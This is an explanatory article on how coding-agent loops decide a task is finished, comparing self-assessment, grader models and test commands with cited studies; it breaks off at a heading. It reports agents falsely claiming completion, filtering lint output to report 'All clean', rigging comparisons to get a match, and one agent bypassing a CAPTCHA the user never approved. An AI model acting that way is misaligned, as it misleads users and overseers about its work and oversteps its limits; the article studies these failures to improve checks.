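# Who decides that an autonomous coding agent has finished: the agent itself, a second model, or a command's exit code

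## How an agent loop ends and what a completion verdict is

An autonomous coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a software project's files, run commands and read their output. A person asks it to do something, such as fix a bug or add a feature, and may not look again until it reports back, so the system needs a way to determine when the work is finished. Developers let the model that writes the code declare the work done, have a second model grade it, or run a command, most often the project's tests, that returns success or failure.

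The choice matters because an agent can stop too early without anyone noticing. A May 2026 VentureBeat article opens with a code-migration agent that finished with its automated checks passing, although several pieces of the code had never been compiled. People took days to catch the problem. The article names no company, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### The agent loop

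On its own, a language model only produces text. To change a file or start a program, it needs an ordinary program around it, called the harness, to act on that text. UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* divide the work among three layers: the model chooses the next step, the harness checks that step against its permissions and passes it on, and the operating system runs the process. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Claude Fable 5 is a model that runs inside Claude Code.

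Model and harness work together in a cycle, the agent loop. As Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains for OpenAI's product, the harness begins by assembling a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model can respond by asking for a tool call, for instance a shell command. The harness then runs the command, appends its output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user and asks for no tool, which ends the turn. A turn in this sense runs from the user's prompt to the message that hands control back, and it can contain hundreds of tool calls. (Anthropic and GitHub use the same word for a single round trip between model and tools, so a limit on "turns" in their products counts something much smaller.)

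Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes one short run. The user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The model calls a tool to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. Through further tool calls, the model reads the source file and its test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its next response is only a sentence stating that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. Because that response contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop and delivers the sentence as the result.

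In this run, the test command returned two results, and neither ended the loop. When the model runs a command inside the loop, the command prints output and returns an exit code, which is 0 for success and any other number for failure. The harness adds both to the model's context as text, such as "2 failed, 14 passed". The model may act on this text, misread it or explain it away. An exit code determines whether the work is finished only if someone has set up the harness to act on it.

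Harnesses offer several places for such an arrangement. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists the events at which Claude Code will run a user's script or prompt. Some occur once per session, at its start and end. Others occur before and after each tool call, and a script that runs before the call can block it, for example when the model tries to delete a directory. The stop hook is the important one for ending the loop, because it runs when the model finishes responding and can make it continue. A harness can also end the loop before the model finishes. Anthropic's development kit lets users cap round trips and spending, but sets neither cap by default. With a cap of two round trips, the run on auth.ts would have ended before the model had edited anything.

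### Three questions about the end of a run

Whether the model has stopped, whether the loop should stop, and whether the task is finished are separate questions, although in a smooth run the answer to all three becomes yes at the same moment. A harness can determine whether the model has stopped by checking for a tool call in the last response. Whether the loop should stop depends on the policy of the person running the agent, who may want it to continue after a premature stop, or to quit at a certain cost with work still left. Whether the task is finished depends on the code and on what the user requested, and can't be determined from the form of the last response. Bolin notes that the closing message may be a question to the user. In that case the model has stopped and the loop should wait for an answer, but the task may have hardly begun.

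GitHub's *The agent loop* describes two separate signals in the company's Copilot CLI agent. The harness emits session.idle whenever the loop ends, but session.task_complete appears only if the model explicitly marks the task as fulfilled. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, the harness treats a stop without that mark as premature. It inserts a message in the user's place, telling the model that it has not yet marked the task complete, and restarts the loop. This policy catches a model that stops without marking the task complete, but not one that marks it complete by mistake, because session.task_complete records only the working model's opinion.

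Other products use the same label whether the agent completed its task or merely stopped. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) read the source code of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and found that any reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to FINISHED. The code defines FINISHED as having completed the current task, and has a separate status, STUCK, for a run that cannot proceed. An agent that replies with only text halfway through a task is therefore recorded as having completed it. Anthropic's kit likewise labels a run "success" if it ended normally, so a developer cannot infer from the label that the code works.

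Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that 13 rely on a signal from the model to end the loop: a keyword in its text, a call to a special "finish" tool, or the absence of a tool call. Three others compute the decision from their own state or from a counter, and the last one's documentation doesn't make clear how it decides. The researchers chose the frameworks for coverage rather than at random, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate for the whole field. The result is consistent with another survey, cited in *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), in which 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used some variant of the plain agent loop. When Wang and colleagues ran agents under the rule that a response without a tool call ends the turn, 45.5% of the runs stalled, because the model produced only text when it should have called a tool.

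A model can also stop and confidently claim success when it has failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of prompts, messages, tool calls and outputs, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. For a coding agent, the outcome is the code in the repository and how it behaves. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed agent runs. Of these, 35 ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified each requirement. In three of them, the agent had seen a discrepancy while checking its work but blamed something else, such as a defect in its own test harness. Because the study counted only failures, it can't show how often such claims are true, but it does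 show that they didn't help identify these runs as failures. A model can also keep working after the task is done. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that one model typically ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. In one harness, it then submitted the patch it already had in 80–87% of those runs.

A loop can end for reasons unrelated to the state of the work, so a careful harness records the reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish five outcomes. DONE means that a check accepted the work, and HALT means that the budget ran out before any check did. PAUSE means that a person still has to approve something, and KILLED means that someone stopped the loop. ERROR means that the check could not produce a verdict, for instance because one of its files was missing. Only DONE is evidence in favour of the work. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026)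 includes a checklist for agent loops that likewise calls for named end states, along with a budget ceiling, a detector for lack of progress, and a rule that an error never counts as success.

### Three judges

A completion verdict is the decision, at the end of a turn, about whether the task is finished. Its reliability depends on what evidence the judge had and where the criteria for "finished" came from.

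| Judge | What it sees | Who supplies the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Working model (self-assessment) | Its own context: the request, its own messages, the tool outputs | The working model, through its reading of the request |
| Grader model | The transcript or, if it has tools, the workspace with the code | Whoever wrote the completion condition, as the grader reads it |
| Check command | The result of a process, which reaches the harness as an exit code | Whoever wrote the command and the tests it runs |

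Claude Code offers all three options. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that by default it stops when the working model judges the work done. A user can instead type a completion condition, which states what must be true at the end, and a separate model checks it after every turn. The user can also install a stop hook that runs a script. People can judge the work too, and the UT Austin slides advise them to inspect the changed lines and the output of the checks, rather than the agent's closing sentence, before accepting anything. But the agent is much less autonomous if a person must inspect every turn.

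The right-hand column of the table matters as much as the middle one. Even when a command delivers the verdict, the working model may have written the tests that the command runs, and so supplied the standard for its own work. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check independent only if it is separate from the worker, does not read the worker's transcript, and sits where the worker cannot alter it. A test suite that the agent can edit fails that definition, and so does a grader model that reads the conversation.

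### A small task

A made-up example is useful for comparing the judges. A user asks an agent to add an option, `--since DATE`, to a command-line tool that prints reports. The request has three requirements:

- With the option, the report contains only the rows from that date onwards.
- An invalid date produces an error.
- Existing reports, which do not use the option, come out exactly as before.

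The project's test suite covers the filtering and the existing reports but has no test for invalid dates. The agent's code filters correctly and leaves the existing reports unchanged, but it silently ignores an invalid date. Someone who types `--since 2026-02-30` gets the complete report and may well take it for a filtered one. The task is unfinished because the user asked for an error in this case.

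### Two kinds of error

A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes work that is incomplete or wrong, and a false rejection when it fails work that is complete and correct. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, calls these errors overclaims and underclaims when an agent assesses its own work, and finds them by comparing the agent's claim with the result of an independent verifier. A false acceptance ends the loop and leaves the fault for whoever uses the code. A false rejection keeps the loop running, which costs money and may lead the agent to damage work that was already right.

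Someone who receives a verdict of "finished" wants to know how likely it is to be true. Three quantities determine this. Let p be the chance that the work is finished when the judge looks at it. Let a be the false-acceptance rate, the share of unfinished work that the judge accepts, and r the false-rejection rate, the share of finished work that it rejects. Then Bayes' rule gives

P(finished | accepted) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a)

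The ratio divides the finished work that the judge accepts by all the work it accepts, finished or not.

A judge with a = 0.2 and r = 0.1 accepts 20% of unfinished tasks and rejects 10% of finished ones. If the agent finishes 70 tasks out of 100, the judge accepts 63 of the finished tasks and 6 of the 30 unfinished ones, so 63 of its 69 acceptances, or 91%, are right. If the tasks are harder and the agent finishes only 30 out of 100, the same judge with the same error rates accepts 27 finished tasks and 14 unfinished ones, so only 66% of its acceptances are right. A verdict of "finished" is therefore less reliable on tasks that the agent usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where people most want a verdict.

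The share of acceptances that are correct depends more on false acceptances than on false rejections. On the harder tasks, cutting a from 0.2 to 0.05 raises this share from 66% to 89%, whereas removing false rejections raises it only to 68%. False rejections instead make the judge's rejections less reliable. On the easier tasks, 7 of the 31 pieces of work it rejects were already finished. A judge that accepts everything has a = 1 and r = 0, and the formula returns p. Its verdict adds nothing to what was already known about the agent, and the same is true of any judge that accepts finished and unfinished work equally often.

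The rate a is an average over many kinds of unfinished work. A judge may catch nearly every fault of one kind and none of another, so the rate may differ from one project to the next. Estimating it requires a check that was not used to reach the verdict. Research on coding agents usually uses hidden tests, which the agent can neither see nor run. The measured error rate then leaves out failures to meet any requirement that the hidden tests don't cover.

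## The working model declares its own work finished

In most agent products, the model that writes the code also decides when the work is finished, often because nobody set up another way to decide. Forms of self-assessment differ in how deliberately the model has to signal that it is done and how much checking the harness requires first, but in all of them the harness acts on the model's own report that it is done.

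### From a text-only reply to an agreed phrase

A reply without a tool call is the least deliberate signal that the work is finished, since it ends the turn whatever the text says. A "finish" tool is clearer, because the model must call it by name. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source coding assistant whose finish tool takes a success flag, a flag for continuing in a new session, and a summary. When the model nears its step limit, it is instructed to call the tool with success set to false and the continue flag set to true. The harness then opens a new session and passes it the summary. If a session breaks off before the model has called the tool, another agent summarises the record and the work continues from there, so an interrupted run isn't treated as a completed one. However, the model sets the success flag itself, so the flag can be wrong.

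Some harnesses also give the model a checklist to work through before it finishes. KISS Sorcar's instructions include a block on verification before finishing, and their testing rules tell the model to run the project's linter and type checker (programs that look for errors without running the code), fix every error they find, and aim for tests of every branch in new code. This includes errors that were there before the agent started, because, Sen explains, a model may otherwise dismiss them as somebody else's problem and finish with a broken build. KISS Sorcar passed 62.2% of Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, against 58% for Claude Code, but that comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the checklist contributes.

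More direct evidence on checklists is not encouraging. The harness openJiuwen asks the model to re-check every stated requirement before it finishes. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that this request went out in 54 of 63 command-line tasks that the model Kimi K3 attempted. The request led to extra testing, but it didn't decide the outcome in any of the few matched pairs of runs that the researchers read. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger instruction. In this benchmark, coding agents build other agents from a written requirement, and in one experiment the researchers told the coding agent to write additional test cases and run its product from end to end. The mean score on a PDF translation task rose from 39.2 to 48.9 out of 100, which is within the variation between runs. On a slide-making task it rose from 29.6 to 31.2, with less spread. Three runs per condition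 are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

In the Ralph loop, the model judges its own work, but a stop hook keeps it working until it prints a completion phrase or reaches a maximum number of iterations. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* plugin, which has more than 196,000 installs, implements the loop for Claude Code. The user supplies the prompt, the iteration limit and the phrase, such as "DONE". If the model tries to end the session without having printed the phrase, the hook sends the same prompt again. The files and version history stay as the model left them, so each pass starts from the work of the one before.

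The Ralph loop checks for the phrase with a string match, which needs no model but establishes only that the working model has written "DONE". In the `--since` task from the previous section, an agent that believes it has finished will print the phrase, and the loop will end with invalid dates still ignored. An agent that has met all three requirements but forgets the phrase will get the prompt again. Like GitHub's autopilot mode, the loop does restart a model that stops by accident, and each repetition gives the model another chance to notice something it missed.

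Automatic repetition can also override a justified stop. In one case from *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, and asked the user to complete it. Two harnesses ended the run there, with a score of zero. Another harness, openJiuwen, found no completion marker in the reply and twice sent a generic message to continue. The model then installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the test, got past it and finished the task. The score went up, but the user lost the chance to decide whether the agent should bypass the CAPTCHA.

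### Who marks a Codex goal complete

OpenAI's Codex has had a related feature since April 2026. The user types `/goal` followed by an outcome, and Codex keeps starting new turns to pursue it. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, calls this OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop, built mainly from prompts that the harness injects at the end of a turn. He writes that Codex loops until "it evaluates" that the goal is complete, where "it" could mean the model or the harness. Shi, in *codex source dive goals*, writes that "the runtime must ask" whether the objective is complete, which suggests that the harness decides. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, however, says the agent changes the goal's state by calling a tool named update_goal.

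In OpenAI's Codex, the working model judges whether its own goal is complete. *Using Goals in Codex*, OpenAI's documentation, says the model can start a goal and mark it complete, while pausing, resuming, clearing and stopping at the budget are left to the user or the system. 60ke's source-code walkthrough, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, quotes a definition of the update_goal tool that accepts only two values, "complete" and "blocked". OpenAI writes that "the evidence decides whether it is done", but the working model reads that evidence and calls the tool. Bamboo, another agent framework, has a copy of the tool and adds a separate evaluator that checks the model's claim before the run stops. OpenAI describes no such evaluator for Codex.

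The harness still controls when the model continues, starting another turn only if the goal is active and within budget, no other work is pending and the user has typed nothing new. If a continuation turn contains no tool call, the harness suppresses the next continuation to prevent a loop. When the budget runs out, the model has to summarise its progress, and the goal counts as budget-limited rather than complete. Work on a goal can therefore stop without anyone having judged it finished.

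Codex also has a checklist. Its continuation prompt requires an audit in which the model compares the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. Vaughan reports that the model must turn the objective into deliverables and match each requirement to its evidence, and that it may not accept passing tests as proof when the objective asks for more than the tests cover. This instruction suits the `--since` task. The project's tests pass, but a careful audit would list "an invalid date produces an error" as a requirement and find no evidence for it. The result depends on whether the model does the audit carefully, which the harness cannot check.

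The wording of the goal also affects when the model declares itself finished. OpenAI contrasts "Improve performance" with a goal that names a benchmark, a limit of 120 milliseconds and a test suite that must keep passing. In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that a model told to "find bugs in [X]" couldn't tell when it was done and kept reporting bugs of no practical importance. Codex found nothing when it was given the exact root cause of a known bug and asked for variants. When it was given one sentence describing the class of bug, it found many, and the company reported nine of them. The second request was broader, so the first answer may have been correct for what was asked, but a user who stopped there would have missed the nine. Trail of Bits treats "no bugs found" as an intermediate result.

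### What a claim of completion is worth

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) measured how often such claims are right, using a benchmark built by their employer, Klavis AI. The benchmark has 69 programming tasks divided into 574 steps, with 5 to 15 steps per task. In one task, the agent writes a Lua interpreter in Java and then takes it through five versions of the language. Each step is a request with a time limit of two to four hours, and it starts from the code the agent itself left behind. When the agent stops, hidden tests grade the result in a separate environment, and the step passes only if every check passes. The tests and instructions come from the same source, such as the official language manual, which reduces the risk that an agent fails because of a requirement it was never given.

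Nine models attempted every task four times. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. To find out what the agents had claimed, the researchers took a sample of 2,157 steps, some passed and some failed, and had a model sort the agents' closing messages into four groups. Among failed steps:

- 52% ended with a report that the step was complete, with no failing check or missing requirement mentioned.
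- 26% ended with a report that named a specific gap.
- 3% ended with a report that gave the time budget as the reason for stopping.
- 19% ended without a final report.

The agents ended 73% of passed steps with an unqualified claim of completion, so they made such claims only slightly more often when they had succeeded than when they had failed.

These figures fit the formula from the previous section. Over all models, 35% of steps pass, so p = 0.35. An unqualified claim counts as acceptance, which gives a false-acceptance rate of a = 0.52. The agents withheld the claim on 27% of the passed steps, so r = 0.27. Then

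P(passed | claimed complete) = (0.35 × 0.73) / (0.35 × 0.73 + 0.65 × 0.52) ≈ 0.43

Out of 1,000 steps, 350 pass and 650 fail. The agents claim completion on about 256 of the passed steps and 338 of the failed ones, so 57% of their claims are wrong. An agent's claim therefore raises the estimated chance that a step passed only from 35% to 43%. Shifting the claim rates for passed and failed steps by 3 points each in the agents' favour, to allow for sampling error, would raise the 43% to 46%. For 90% of claims to be right when 35% of steps pass, the agents would have to claim completion on about 4% of failed steps instead of 52%.

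The average conceals large differences between models. For three of them, Zeng and colleagues give both the overall failure rate and the share of claims that were wrong:

| Model | Steps that pass | Steps that pass when the agent claims completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 62% |
| Grok 4.7 | 14% | 18% |
| All nine models | 35% | 43% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong in 26% of its claims of completion, and Grok 4.7 in 82%. Much of that gap comes from how well the models program rather than how well they judge their own work. A claim of completion multiplies the odds of success by roughly 2.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.3 for Grok 4.7. If Grok 4.7's claims were as informative as Claude Opus 5.5's, about three quarters of them would still be wrong, because so little of its work passes.

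These results need some caution because Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, sorted the closing messages. It didn't know which model had written a message or whether the step had passed. A second round of labelling agreed with the first in 94.5% of cases, which suggests the labels are consistent, but a human reader might still disagree with them. The models also ran in different harnesses, so the table compares combinations of model and harness.

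The standard for passing is also strict. About a fifth of the steps require faster code, and these fail unless the new code beats a reference solution. In 88.2% of these failures, the output was correct but the code was too slow, and some users would have accepted that work.

Agents that falsely claimed to be finished had stopped because they judged the work complete, or at least good enough to hand over, not because they were short of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the nine models the median failed step ended with 77 to 93 minutes left. When the same model passed a step in some sessions and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long.

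In a chain of tasks, a false acceptance also affects later steps. A step succeeded 70.2% of the time after a passed step, but only 14.1% of the time after a failed one. Part of this difference reflects the difficulty of the tasks, since an agent that fails once on a project will probably fail on it again. But after a failed step, the agent was also building on code it had wrongly declared finished, and later steps usually re-test earlier behaviour.

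### False claims in other settings

Hidden tests show whether a claim was wrong, but not whether the agent could have known. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues checked whether the agent's closing report contradicted its own record of the session, the files it delivered or the feedback it received. They found contradictions in 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one. All nine of these reports claimed completion, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure contradicted the evidence. The combined rate of about 15% is well below the 57% in Multi-step SWE, but it excludes agents that were wrong in good faith. The newly built agents performed poorly, averaging 11.2 out of 100 on cases that their builders hadn't seen.

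All 35 closing reports in *Finding the Right Fit* claimed that every requirement had been verified, but they came from a single pairing, openJiuwen with Kimi K3, so they can't represent coding agents in general. Other pairings were more candid in Multi-step SWE, where a quarter of failed steps ended with the agent admitting a gap.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions of ordinary use from 1,639 software projects. It used a model to extract and classify episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. For example, an agent would say that an upload or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that it had not. The share was 26.66% in command-line tools and 20.36% in code editors.

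That 22.58% is a share of complaints, not an error rate for claims of completion, because the study doesn't count true claims or false ones that nobody noticed or that a developer quietly fixed. Self-reporting problems rose as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the rise wasn't statistically significant within editors or command-line tools taken separately, so a shift towards command-line tools may account for some of it. Among episodes of all types with a visible resolution, agents corrected 2.99% unprompted and 91.49% only after an objection from the developer, which an unattended agent wouldn't receive.

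### Why an agent's checks agree with its mistakes

Most of these agents did test their work before declaring it finished. But every test needs a test oracle, a way to determine the correct output, and an agent that writes its own tests usually bases the oracle on its own reading of the task. If the agent misreads the task, the code and the test will share the same mistake, and the test will pass.

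Suppose the agent in the `--since` example takes the requirement about invalid dates to mean that the program mustn't crash. It writes a test that gives the program `2026-02-30` and checks that it still produces a report. The test passes, which looks like evidence that the agent met the requirement, even though it didn't.

Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in their failed runs. In one, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program that lays out web pages. The program passed every test the agent could see but gave the wrong size to "floats", elements that text flows around. The visible tests included only 2 on floats, compared with 22 in the hidden tests. Runs that passed the same steps differed from the failed ones mainly in what they checked their work against. On a task about TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent conformance suite in a successful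 run and fixed the bugs it exposed, while Gemini 4 Argon tested against only one existing implementation in a failed run. In another task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In a different run, the agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the change and reversed it. These cases were selected, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how much of the failure rate it explains.

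An agent can also adjust the comparison until it gives the desired answer. One task in *Finding the Right Fit* is to design a small games console whose video output must match a reference image exactly. The agent can't see the reference, so Kimi K3, running in openJiuwen, wrote its own model of the console to compare with. Real repairs cut the mismatch by more than a factor of a hundred. To remove the rest, the agent compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the actual output, got zero differences and took this as proof. When the harness asked for a re-check, the agent spent seven more turns applying the same comparison and again reported an exact match. Compared with the hidden reference, 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong. In another harness, the same model fixed the defect itself and passed. The re-check failed because it sent the model back to the same evidence, and a reminder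 to check again can't give an agent a reliable test that it lacks.

Sometimes an agent sees evidence that its work is wrong and explains it away. In Multi-step SWE, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of arguments in an email command to satisfy a test it had written, even though this violated the standard in its workspace. Claude Fable 5.1 ran a type checker, saw that it flagged 11 methods, and judged them acceptable. In the harness study's three cases of this kind, each discrepancy the agent dismissed corresponded to a test that its work then failed.

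### The case for self-assessment

Self-assessment is still a sensible default for many tasks. The agent writes a closing message anyway, so self-assessment needs no extra model call, whereas a grader model needs at least one and has to reread the transcript or the code. Self-assessment does use more tokens if the agent has to work through a long checklist. A false claim of completion does little harm when the edit is small and the user will look at it right away.

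The working model also has the fullest context of any judge. It has the user's request, the files it opened, the output of its commands and any shortcut it took along the way. A check command has none of this. In the `--since` example, the test suite covers two of the three requirements and will pass, while the working model has all three and could correctly answer "not finished". The model also makes good use of clear signals during the work. *Finding the Right Fit* examined 192 failure signals and the agents' responses. The model initiated 180 of the responses itself, and it resolved 116 of the 133 cases where it diagnosed the problem or wrote a targeted fix.

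Some work has no test to run. In an example from OpenAI, Codex was given the goal of reproducing the results of a finance paper, *Deep Hedging*. Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations and trained replacement models, but an exact reproduction was impossible because the paper's original random seeds and saved models were unavailable. The goal asked for a report that separated what Codex had reproduced, what it had only approximated and what remained blocked. A pass or fail result would not have recorded those distinctions. The example is a vendor's demonstration of its own product and does not measure how often such reports are accurate.

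The most useful part of an agent's self-assessment may be the gaps it admits. In Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a gap in its work in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%. A harness can act on these admissions without trusting the model's claims of success. If the model reports a failing check in its closing report, the harness can send it back to work. In 26% of failed steps, the agent reported a gap and stopped anyway with a median of 66 minutes left, so a harness could have sent it back. Whether the extra time would have produced working code is unknown, because failing agents seldom used the time they had.

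## A second model judges from the transcript

A harness can also let a grader model, instead of the working model, decide whether the task is complete. The grader is a separate model call that writes no code, and the simplest kind reads only the transcript. Claude Code's `/goal` command uses this kind of grader, while the Codex command of the same name lets the working model decide. Sean Brownell, a solutions director at the software company Sprinklr, defended the separation to VentureBeat by calling the working model "the worst judge of whether it's done". But a grader that reads only the transcript still depends on the working model, which determines what the transcript contains.

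### How /goal reaches a verdict

The user types `/goal` and a completion condition, such as all tests in a folder passing and the linter reporting no problems. The condition is also the first instruction, so the working model starts on it at once. When the model ends its turn, Claude Code runs a prompt-based stop hook, which asks a model a question instead of running a script. Anthropic suggests using a model for decisions that need judgment rather than fixed rules.

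Users can also write their own hook of this kind. In an example on the documentation site jaan-to, the hook prompts a model to judge whether Claude should stop and whether all tasks are complete. The model must reply with a true-or-false field and a reason. A hook in a settings file applies to every session that file covers, while `/goal` sets one up for the current session only.

The `/goal` hook sends the condition and the conversation so far to what Anthropic calls the small fast model, by default Haiku. This grader returns a verdict with a short reason. If the verdict is "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. If it is "not yet met", Claude Code starts another turn, and the working model uses the reason as guidance. The grader can also declare the condition impossible, which ends the loop. If a background command is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones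 the verdict so the grader doesn't judge a half-finished test run.

The grader's reason is an advantage over the Ralph loop, which sends the same prompt again whatever went wrong. If the reason is that the tests passed but the linter never ran, the agent can start the next turn by running the linter. Anthropic describes the grader's token use as typically negligible compared with that of the main turns.

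### The working model supplies the evidence

The `/goal` grader judges the work from the working model's messages, its tool calls and their output. The grader doesn't run commands or open files, so it has no evidence of its own. For example, it has no result to check if the working model never tests an invalid date, and it gets only part of a command's output if that is all the model prints.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that ran Biome, a linter, and filtered the output to lines containing "Checked". The only remaining line gave the number of files checked and stated that no fixes had been applied. The agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line alongside error messages. A grader applying the condition "the lint step is clean"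 to the first run could have requested the full output, but couldn't have obtained it on its own.

In another of their cases, the record already contained the contradiction. An agent pushed a fix and reported the production service "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on showed an older version of the code. A grader that compared the version identifiers could have caught the mistake. The grader's quality matters here because a better model will notice more. In the Biome case, even a perfect grader could only have recognised that the evidence was insufficient.

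### Conditions that output can prove

Because of this limitation, Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the working model's own output can demonstrate. A good condition names one measurable end state and the check that proves it, such as "`npm test` exits 0" (`npm test` is the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests). It also lists anything that must stay unchanged, such as other test files. A condition can be up to 4,000 characters long.

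For the `--since` task, a user might write "the `--since` option works and all tests pass". The agent adds the option, runs the project's tests and shows that they pass. The grader has no reason to object, although the program still ignores invalid dates. A more careful condition would require three things:

- The test command exits 0.
- Running the report with `--since 2026-02-30` prints an error and exits with a nonzero code.
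- `git diff` shows no changes to the existing tests.

With this condition, the grader can return "not yet met" and give the reason that the transcript contains no run with an invalid date. The working model then runs the command with an invalid date, gets a complete report instead of an error, and has a fault to fix. The improvement comes mostly from the user, who thought of the invalid date and included it in the condition. The grader contributes by returning "not yet met" until the evidence appears.

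Even when a condition mentions an exit code, a model still decides whether the condition has been met, because the grader only reads about the exit code in the transcript. The grader may overlook that the agent edited the code after the last passing run, and accept an exit code of 0 that came from an earlier version. `/goal` handles a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns" the same way. The working model reports its progress against the limit, and the grader judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached.

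### Judges that miss false success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied runs in which an agent claimed success but had failed, and tested whether other models could identify these runs by reading about them.

The larger of Advani's two collections comes from tau2-bench, in which agents act as customer-service staff for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program judges each run by comparing the final database state with the required one. Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's closing message and found that the agent claimed success in 36%, admitted failure in 44% and was ambiguous in the rest. False claims of success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success,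 it tended to reason that the action must have worked, without checking whether it had.

Five models then judged a sample of 295 runs under five prompts. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, and Advani combined the two answers into a suspicion score. He measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a judge below 0.5 tends to give real successes the higher suspicion scores.

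| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | All the agent's prose removed | Full transcript plus task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not run |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not run |

One of the other two prompts gave the judge a checklist, and the other told it to go through the run turn by turn. They produced scores between 0.458 and 0.590. No combination exceeded 0.65. With about 200 runs per score, the standard error is roughly 0.04, so most of these scores can't be distinguished from chance. The specification in the last column gave the judge the expected actions and the evaluation criteria, which the agent never saw. Adding it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.632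 and made no difference to Llama's.

Advani attributes the failure to confident closing language. He compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both, so a judge able to recognise failure should have rated them about equally suspicious. Instead, every combination of judge and prompt rated the runs where the agent admitted failing as more suspicious, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30. He also had a model rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to claim success, leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

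The rewriting test is good evidence that closing language sways these judges, but closing language can't explain all of their mistakes. Removing the closing message helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only moderately and made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. Even with all of the agent's prose removed, the judges had trouble telling from the tool calls and their results whether the task was done.

#### The AppWorld results

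The second collection comes from AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When they finish, they record success or failure in a database. Two of the four agent designs never recorded a failure, so Advani left them out. Agents of the other two designs claimed success in 75.8% of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

Three models judged 200 of these AppWorld runs with three prompts, and the best AUROC was 0.537. This doesn't show that judges can't tell finished work from unfinished work, because all 200 runs had failed. Half were false successes and half were honest failures. The judges had to answer whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was always no, and a judge that gave that answer with the same confidence each time would score 0.5.

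Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.274 and 0.368, so it rated the false successes above the honest failures even without seeing the closing messages. Advani concludes that judges treat a long, complex series of actions as a sign of completion. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of closing language. On easy tasks, the false successes averaged 23 calls and the honest failures 37, so a judge that relied only on the number of calls should have rated the false successes lower.

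#### A cheaper detector

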